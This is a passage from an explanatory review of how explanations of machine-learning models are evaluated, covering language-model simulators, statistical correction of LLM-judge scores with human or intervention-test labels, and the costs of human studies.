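Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mainly solve the classification task and adjust only slightly for the explanation. On IMDB film reviews, simulators gave the correct label almost every time, whichever prompt they received. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, their scores for predicting its output must have stayed near 0.5.

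In another case, a classifier had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described a pattern that supports the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another described a pattern that counts against that class with the words "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty". Both methods scored 0.712 when averaged over three kinds of prompt, although the first description seems much more informative.

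The gains may also have been small because the explanations contained little useful information. Poché and colleagues cannot exclude this, but they think a flaw in the test is more likely because the same pattern appeared with three kinds of explanation and three simulators. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the suspected shortcut, since a simulator that cannot easily solve the task itself would depend more on the explanation. Instructing the simulator to reproduce the classifier's label even when its own answer would differ generally lowered its score.

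ConSim hides the class names so that the simulator can't succeed through knowledge of the task alone. The simulator sees "Class_0" instead of "surgeon" and has to learn what the label means from the examples and explanations. Without either, it should do no better than chance.

But when class names are hidden, an explanation can raise the score by revealing which class a label stands for. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately empty explanation that names the predicted class as the reason for the prediction. With visible class names, this amounts to "surgeon, because surgeon", but with hidden names the simulator can use it to work out that Class_0 means "surgeon" and then classify the texts by itself. This baseline scored higher than every real concept method in the hidden-name test, although it gives no information about how the classifier works. Removing class names from the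 explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a phrase such as "performs operations" reveals the same label.

Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the explained model's errors in the test, so that solving the task is not enough for a high score. Whenever evaluators hide class names, they should add a baseline that only leaks the labels and require real methods to beat it. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that simulators cannot rely on what they learned in training. The researchers also advise using several simulators, preferring the stronger ones and reporting their results separately. Evaluators should repeat the test with enough samples for stable estimates, and report the size and statistical significance of the improvement.

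The study used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. Larger simulators might follow explanations better, but they would probably also be better at solving familiar tasks without explanations, so the tests would still need to be difficult.

### Well-rated explanations that did not help

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model that forecast the weekly electricity consumption of a household near Paris. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations from SHAP scores for each forecast. In an earlier study, language-model judges had rated explanations of this kind highly, with average quality scores of 4.29 out of 5 for GPT-4o's and 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1's.

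The same two language models then stood in for human readers, making 2,730 judgements across five experiments. In each comparison below, the models saw the SHAP scores either with or without the prose, so the difference between the two conditions measures what the prose added.

| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
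| The same task, with a check for irrelevant prose | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on distorted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. In the check for irrelevant prose, an explanation of a different week gave 45.8 percent accuracy, close to the result with no prose.

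The three experiments on error size are weak tests of usefulness, because the readers could barely do the task. They chose among four ranges, and 29 of the 60 forecasts fell in the same one. Always choosing that range would have been right 48 percent of the time, more often than the readers were in either of the two experiments that used all 60 forecasts. The task also differs from simulation in the strict sense, because readers estimated how wrong the model was rather than predicting its output.

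Counterfactual simulation means predicting how a model's output will change when its inputs change. In a study by Lukassen and colleagues, these predictions were 4.6 points more accurate with the prose explanations. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.79 to 2.37, so the explanations could slightly reduce the odds of a correct prediction or more than double them. Lukassen and colleagues did not detect a benefit, but their study was too small to rule out a worthwhile one.

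The clearest effect of the prose was harmful. The researchers distorted the past consumption figures so that they did not fit the season, then had the model forecast from them. The prose described the resulting SHAP scores accurately, but readers who saw it spotted half as many of these unreliable forecasts as readers who did not. They also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts, 98.3 percent compared with 95.0 percent, so the prose seems to have made them more trusting in general. An explanation can accurately report what influenced a forecast and still distract readers from a problem with the data.

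Lukassen and colleagues also concluded that prose raises readers' confidence whatever its content, but the evidence for this is less convincing. On a 5-point scale, average confidence was 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with an explanation for a different week. The increase with the mismatched explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment, prose did not significantly raise confidence beyond the increase from the numerical information.

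### A simulator that chose the best writing

A language model asked to predict may still judge quality. Urban (2026), in *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, gave a simulator examples of news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarising model. The simulator then had to identify DistilBART's summary of a new article among five candidates. The other four were two summaries by language models, one that a person had written for the article, and one of a different article.

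The simulator was Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text. It identified the right summary 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. It chose Llama 3's more detailed summary 84.5 percent of the time. Urban then added the sentences or phrases that had most influenced DistilBART in each example. Accuracy ranged from 4.2 to 6.8 percent, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

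Selene Mini belongs to the Llama family, so it might have favoured Llama's summaries. But when Urban removed them, it mostly chose the human-written ones. It chose DistilBART's 32.2 percent of the time, slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four summaries. Showing Llama's summaries as examples of what DistilBART would not write raised accuracy on the five-way task only to 11.4 percent. In one case, Selene Mini correctly described DistilBART's style as concise and plain, then attributed that style to Llama's summary and chose it.

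The explanations were also a poor match for the task. Several candidates could draw on the same opening sentences of an article, so knowing which sentences DistilBART had used did not distinguish its summary from the others. A better simulator might not have benefited from the explanations either. The thesis therefore provides little evidence about whether the explanations were faithful, but it shows why evaluators should first check that a simulator can do the task.

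### Explaining players with unusual habits

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* makes it harder for a simulator to succeed through general knowledge. The models being explained play Crafter, a computer game in which players gather resources, make tools and face monsters. The researchers trained one model to seek diamonds, another to collect as many items as possible, and a third to avoid attacking monsters, so someone who knows the game but not the model cannot reliably predict its next move.

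A simulator, the language model Qwen3-32B, uses each explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do if something in the game were different, such as whether it has iron. The researchers make each change and run the player, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Qwen3-32B also rates the explanations.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Rated informativeness (0–1) | Rated fluency (0–1) |
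|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of explanation tools, without a language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Language model that also tests its claims on the player | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The language model rated explanations as equally informative whether or not their claims had been tested, but the tested explanations led to more than twice as many correct predictions. When the writer reconsidered its draft without running the player, the score was only 0.18.

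Part of the advantage may come from how the benchmark chooses its questions. Each explanation is tested on its own predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims can face an easier test than one that describes a whole strategy. A writer that has already run the player under altered conditions can also report what happened, and the simulator may then have to predict something very similar. The researchers did not compare this writer with one that could run the player just as often but did not test specific claims.

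They also applied a version of the test to three familiar datasets, on diabetes, reoffending and German credit, where a random explanation should score 0.5. The language model without tools scored highest, at 0.74, and the one that tested its claims scored 0.70. The model without tools could apparently predict the classifiers' outputs from general knowledge.

The researchers then removed each classifier's most important feature, such as the number of prior crimes, and retrained it. The average score of the language model without tools fell to between 0.60 and 0.68, depending on which of the paper's conflicting figures is correct. The language model that tested its claims stayed at about 0.70. The effect was uneven, and the language model without tools improved on the diabetes data.

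### What correct predictions leave open

An explanation can lead to correct predictions while misdescribing how the model works. In the earlier example, the credit model refuses loans because of the repayment period. If longer loans tend to be larger, an evaluator who is told that the model refuses loans because of the amount will still predict most decisions correctly. The evaluator can expose the error by testing a small loan with a long repayment period, but only if they think to try one.

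A model might calculate a sum or recall it from training, and give the same answer either way. If the two methods agree on every input, simulation cannot distinguish them, but an experiment on the model's internal states might. The difference does not matter to an applicant who wants to know what would get a loan approved, but it could matter to a researcher who wants to know whether further training will change the model's behaviour.

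A low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, either. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's weights describe it perfectly but are almost useless to a human simulator. They also note that a model might not classify pigs as omnivores. Its answer that pigs cannot use chopsticks would then be consistent with its explanation that omnivores can, but the method would count it as a failure.

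Subtracting the accuracy without an explanation corrects for what a simulator can already predict, but it also makes the score depend on which simulator is used. A faithful explanation scores zero if it only confirms what the simulator would have predicted anyway. The same explanation could help a simulator with different assumptions, so a score of zero means only that the explanation did not improve this simulator's predictions for these inputs.

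Plausibility can also affect an explanation's score if the simulator disregards explanations that seem strange. Two Gemma 3 models approved loan applications written in a formal tone more often than informal ones. A simulator might disregard an explanation that reports this and predict decisions from the applicants' finances instead, so a true explanation would score poorly. Chen and colleagues told their simulators to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant, which should reduce this problem. Poché and colleagues' experience with explicit instructions suggests that evaluators should check whether simulators follow them.

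Even a simulator that uses explanations well may not show what helps people. It can process a long list of scores that a person would find tiring or confusing, and it may already have information that a person would need the explanation to supply. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about what the explanations imply, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much the explanations improve each reader's predictions. Neither the electricity study nor the Crafter benchmark tested its explanations on people.

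The difference would matter more if developers trained models to write explanations that raise a simulator's score, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Training could favour wording that helps the simulator but not a human reader. To check for this, an evaluator could give people and the simulator the same altered inputs, with and without the explanations, and see whether the same explanations improve both sets of predictions.

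## Combining human labels, judges and tests on the model

An evaluator can use a few trustworthy labels to correct a cheap judge's average score. The evaluator measures the judge's average error on the labeled explanations, then subtracts it from the judge's average over a much larger collection. A label here is any verdict that the evaluator trusts more than the judge's, such as a human rating or the result of an intervention test.

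### Correcting the judge's average

Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to many other statistics and to predictions from any machine-learning system. For an average, the estimate is

corrected average = judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average error on labelled items,

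where the error is the judge's score minus the label.

Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of 10,000 explanations. The evaluator draws another 200 at random from the same source and has both people and the judge rate them. The judge passes 80 percent of the 200 and people pass 70 percent, so the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high and the corrected estimate is 70 percent.

The judge makes the estimate more precise by showing whether the labelled sample is typical, even though the corrected estimate here matches the 70 percent of the sample that people passed. If the judge had passed 84 percent of the 200 in the sample and people 73 percent, the sample would probably have been a little better than the rest, and the corrected estimate would be 80 − 11 = 69 percent.

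With *f* for the judge's score, *Y* for the label, *n* labelled items and *N* unlabelled ones, the standard error is

√(Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*).

The standard error of the combined estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about the same explanation, so the two pass rates are not enough to calculate it. Suppose the judge passes 25 explanations that people reject, and rejects 5 that people pass. Then Var(*f* − *Y*) is 0.14, the standard error is 2.7 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 75 percent. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.2 points.

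A judge that passed 80 percent of explanations at random would make the estimate worse, with a standard error of 4.3 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items − judge's average on labelled items).

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator calculates the best weight from the labelled sample. In each row of the table below, the judge passes 80 percent of the explanations and people pass 70 percent.

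| Disagreements in 200 | Correlation of judge and labels | Standard error, weight of 1 | Standard error, best weight | Labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.76 | 2.2 points | 2.1 points | 467 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 2.7 points | 2.5 points | 326 |
| 76 (random judge) | 0 | 4.3 points | 3.2 points | 200 |

The method assumes that the labelled explanations come from the same source as the others, and that nobody used their labels to develop the judge. If the evaluator has rewritten the judge's prompt until it does well on those 200, the judge's error on them will be smaller than its error elsewhere. The method also corrects only the average, so the evaluator learns that about 70 percent of the explanations deserve to pass, but not which of the judge's passes are mistakes.

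### How many labels a judge can save

When there are many unlabelled items and the judge has the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls to

(1 − *r*²) × Var(*Y*)/*n*,

where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. Each label is then worth 1/(1 − *r*²) labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 makes each worth 1.3, a correlation of 0.7 makes it worth about 2, and a correlation of 0.9 makes it worth 5.3.

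The correlation has to be between scores for individual explanations on the quality the evaluator wants to estimate. XAI-Arena's figure of 0.693 cannot be used in this formula because it comes from comparing averages across eight different criteria. Using it would suggest that the judge doubles the value of each label.

A judge that is a poor replacement for a person can still be excellent for this purpose. Han and colleagues imagine a judge whose scores have a 0.95 correlation with people's but a kappa of only 0.45, because it scores answers 0.3 points too low. The correction removes a constant error completely, and at that correlation each human label would be worth about ten labels used without the judge.

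High agreement with human labels can be useless. If 90 percent of explanations are good and a judge passes 90 percent at random, it will be right 82 percent of the time, even though its verdicts have zero correlation with quality. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no level of agreement short of 100 percent guarantees that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. They also show that a judge with 90 percent agreement can overestimate or underestimate a method's average score by 10 points. Two methods would therefore have to differ by more than 20 points to guarantee that the uncorrected judge ranks them correctly.

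Their main result is a limit on how many labels a judge can save when it is no better than the model it evaluates. For pass-or-fail scores, if the judge's accuracy is no higher than the model's true pass rate, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true labels is at most 0.5. An unbiased correction based on random samples can then at most halve the number of true labels needed for the same precision.

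This limit applies when most explanations are good. Suppose 10 in every 100 are bad and the judge makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 10 bad explanations and 10 good ones. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. In the table above, 30 percent of the explanations are bad and the judge is wrong about only 10 or 15 percent, so the limit of two does not apply. The judge in the top row more than doubles the value of the labels, but the one below it does not.

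Dorner and colleagues checked how much labelling judges could save on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and on comparisons of chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail scores, the best possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These judges are now old, but the limit is mathematical, so it also holds for newer ones. Savings could still be larger when judging is much easier than the task itself, as it may be when the judge can compare an explanation with a reference.

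### Comparing two explanation methods

A judge that makes the same kinds of mistake on every method's explanations still distorts the comparison between them. In the example with 30 disagreements, the judge passes 96 percent of the good explanations (its sensitivity) and rejects 58 percent of the bad ones (its specificity). If 90 percent of one method's explanations are good and 50 percent of another's are, the judge will pass about 91 and 69 percent, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 22.

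*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects for this with the two rates, which evaluators estimate from labelled items. The 2025 paper also shows that a judge close to chance level needs far more labels. The correction amounts to

true share = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and the denominator approaches zero as the judge approaches chance, so small mistakes in the estimated rates have large effects.

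The two rates measured on one method's explanations may not hold for other methods. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons are more fragile than single estimates because a correction may not suit both sides equally well. An evaluator can avoid this problem by labelling a separate sample for each method, but comparing five methods then takes five labelled samples.

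### When a judge can replace a rater

Some researchers want to stop collecting human ratings altogether. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a language-model judge can replace human raters. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated.

The evaluator sets one rater aside and checks, for each item, whether that rater or the judge agrees more closely with the remaining raters. Ties count as a success for both. The judge beats the rater if its success rate is significantly higher than the rater's minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The evaluator repeats this for every rater, adjusts for the number of comparisons, and accepts the judge if it beats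 at least half of them.

Suppose that over 100 explanations the judge is closer on 12, the expert is closer on 16, and they tie on 72. Ties count as successes for both, so the judge's success rate is 84 percent and the expert's is 88 percent. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the expert's rate to 68 percent. The judge's rate is significantly higher than that (*t* = 3.0), so the judge wins although it did slightly worse. Passing the test therefore means that the judge is not worse than a typical rater by more than the allowance, which the evaluator chooses.

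Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten collections of ratings of items such as summaries, restaurant reviews and pictures of skin lesions. For nine of the ten collections, at least one model passed with some way of prompting. Success depended on the question, however. All the models that could process images passed on the colour of the lesions, for example, but struggled with their shape. A judge that has passed for clarity would therefore need a new test before it replaced people in rating actionability.

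A poor judge can also pass when most of the human ratings are the same. People gave 89 percent of the summaries the top score for consistency with the original article. A small Mistral model, which also gave mostly top scores, was the only one to pass on that criterion without examples in the prompt, though its correlation with people across all four criteria was 0.12. The judges of software explanations might have benefited in the same way, since they could do best by approving everything. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores. They also suggest reporting how well the raters agree, so that nobody can make a judge look good by comparing it with careless people.

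In many studies, different people rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) allows for this by drawing several human ratings for each item, replacing one with the judge's, and checking whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough for the test, and language models passed it in about half of the cases examined.

### Substitutes for people in experiments

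Researchers also use language models in place of experiment participants, for example when a simulator, rather than a human reader, predicts a model's outputs. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of justifying this. One is to show that the model's answers resemble people's in some studies and then treat the two as interchangeable in similar ones. The other is to collect human answers in the study itself and use them to correct the model's answers statistically, for example with prediction-powered inference.

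To be interchangeable with people in an experiment, a simulator must do more than answer accurately. It must not have seen the experiment's materials in training, or its success on known studies will overstate its success on new ones. Its errors must also be unrelated to the conditions the experiment compares. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy at predicting a credit model's outputs from 60 to 65 percent, and a simulator's from 57.5 to 67.5 percent. Both average 62.5 percent, but the explanation appears to help by 10 points with the simulator and only 5 with people.

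Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who used language models in place of human participants could therefore find that almost any explanation helps.

Statistical correction prevents this, but so far it has done little to reduce the amount of human data needed. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped only as much as adding at most 1,275 more human decisions. In two social surveys, the gain was up to 14 percent. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data for a reliable correction would be just as happy using the human data alone. With gains this small, the answer will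 often be yes. Ratings of a text may be more predictable than moral choices, so language-model judges of explanations could replace more human data.

### The choice of trusted label

All of these methods treat the label as correct. The corrected average has the same expected value as the average label, whatever scores the judge gives. If the labels measure the wrong quality, the correction moves the judge's average towards the wrong answer.

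In the earlier example of 200 explanations, half are faithful and people approve the 85 percent that are plausible. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many are faithful and has a judge that approves 92 percent. Correcting the judge with human ratings gives about 85 percent, which is a good estimate of plausibility but 35 points too high for faithfulness. Correcting it with accurate intervention tests gives about 50 percent.

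The alternative annotator test has the same limitation. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts such as pass or fail, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict of the human raters. A judge that copied the plausibility panel would therefore pass easily. An evaluator with a reliable outside standard can instead check whether the judge or a human rater matches it more often. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of this comparison in which a single trusted expert provides the standard, and the result of a test on the model could replace the expert's verdict.

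When intervention tests provide the labels, human ratings are another cheap and possibly biased score. Dorner and colleagues note that their results hold for crowdworkers as well as language models. An evaluator who already has 10,000 human ratings could correct them with a few hundred tests, in the same way as a judge's scores.

The correction would be valid but might barely reduce the number of tests needed. In the 200-explanation example, the correlation between the panel's approval and faithfulness is 0.14, so 200 intervention tests combined with any number of ratings give about the same precision as 204 tests alone. A judge that copied the panel would do no better, although it would be perfect for estimating the panel's own approval rate.

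Intervention tests can also mislabel explanations. If a test passes 90 percent of faithful explanations and 20 percent of unfaithful ones, the estimate in this example will be 55 percent instead of 50. The corrected figure estimates the share of explanations that would pass that particular test, which is narrower than faithfulness.

### What £1,000 buys

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of an explanation method's outputs ordinary readers find clear. XAI-Arena paid about £1.08 each time a person read and rated an explanation, and its judge might have cost a penny per call. The evaluator can spend the whole budget on people, or spend about £100 to have the judge rate 10,000 unlabelled explanations and the remaining £890 or so on people.

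To measure faithfulness, the evaluator uses intervention tests instead of ratings. We assume that each test costs £2, mostly for a person to check that the altered input is realistic. For the table, we also assume that 70 percent of readers' ratings are favourable, 50 percent of explanations pass the test, and all labels are independent.

| Aim and method | Trusted labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
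| Clarity: people only | 923 | ±3.0 points |
| Clarity: people and a judge, correlation 0.5 | 820 | ±2.8 points |
| Clarity: people and a judge, correlation 0.7 | 820 | ±2.3 points |
| Faithfulness: tests only | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| Faithfulness: tests and a judge, correlation 0.14 | 447 | ±4.6 points |
| Faithfulness: tests and a judge, correlation 0.8 | 447 | ±2.9 points |

The judge improves the estimate of clarity only modestly because lay readers are cheap. With this division of the money, a judge whose correlation with readers was below about 0.35 would make the estimate worse, because the human ratings given up to pay for it would have helped more. When the readers are lawyers or doctors, the judge's calls cost almost nothing compared with the readers' fees, so any useful correlation saves a substantial amount of money.

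For measuring faithfulness, a judge that can only recognise plausible text is not worth paying for. A judge with more information, such as the rules behind a decision, might reach a correlation of 0.8 with the test results and be well worth paying for. The evaluator can estimate a judge's correlation from a pilot of about 100 tests. If it is 0.14 in the pilot, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.33, and even at the upper end, each test combined with the judge's scores would be worth only 1.12 tests alone.

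Some tests need no human checking. If a program can alter the input and run the model for a few pence, the evaluator can test all 10,000 explanations instead of estimating their pass rate from a sample. The evaluator may still need a language model to list the factors that each explanation names.

### Questions that need real users

Neither budget measures whether an explanation helps anyone. To measure that, the trusted label has to record what people do with the explanation, such as how accurately they predict the model's outputs.

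Such experiments can be affordable. Detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 percent in the accuracy of lay readers' predictions takes about 353 people who see the explanation and 353 who don't, if each makes one prediction. At £1.08 each, this would cost about £765. If a corrected simulator added 13 percent to the effective sample, as in the study of moral dilemmas, the evaluator would need about 80 fewer people and save less than £90.

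Participants in the experiment also have to come from the group that will use the explanations. Prolific participants can show whether the public understands a letter, but not whether an explanation helps a radiologist notice a wrong diagnosis sooner. Replacing participants with language models is particularly risky for groups the models imitate badly. Hullman and colleagues report evidence that models imitate older people and historically disadvantaged groups less accurately, and some of the applicants who most need a good explanation may belong to these groups.
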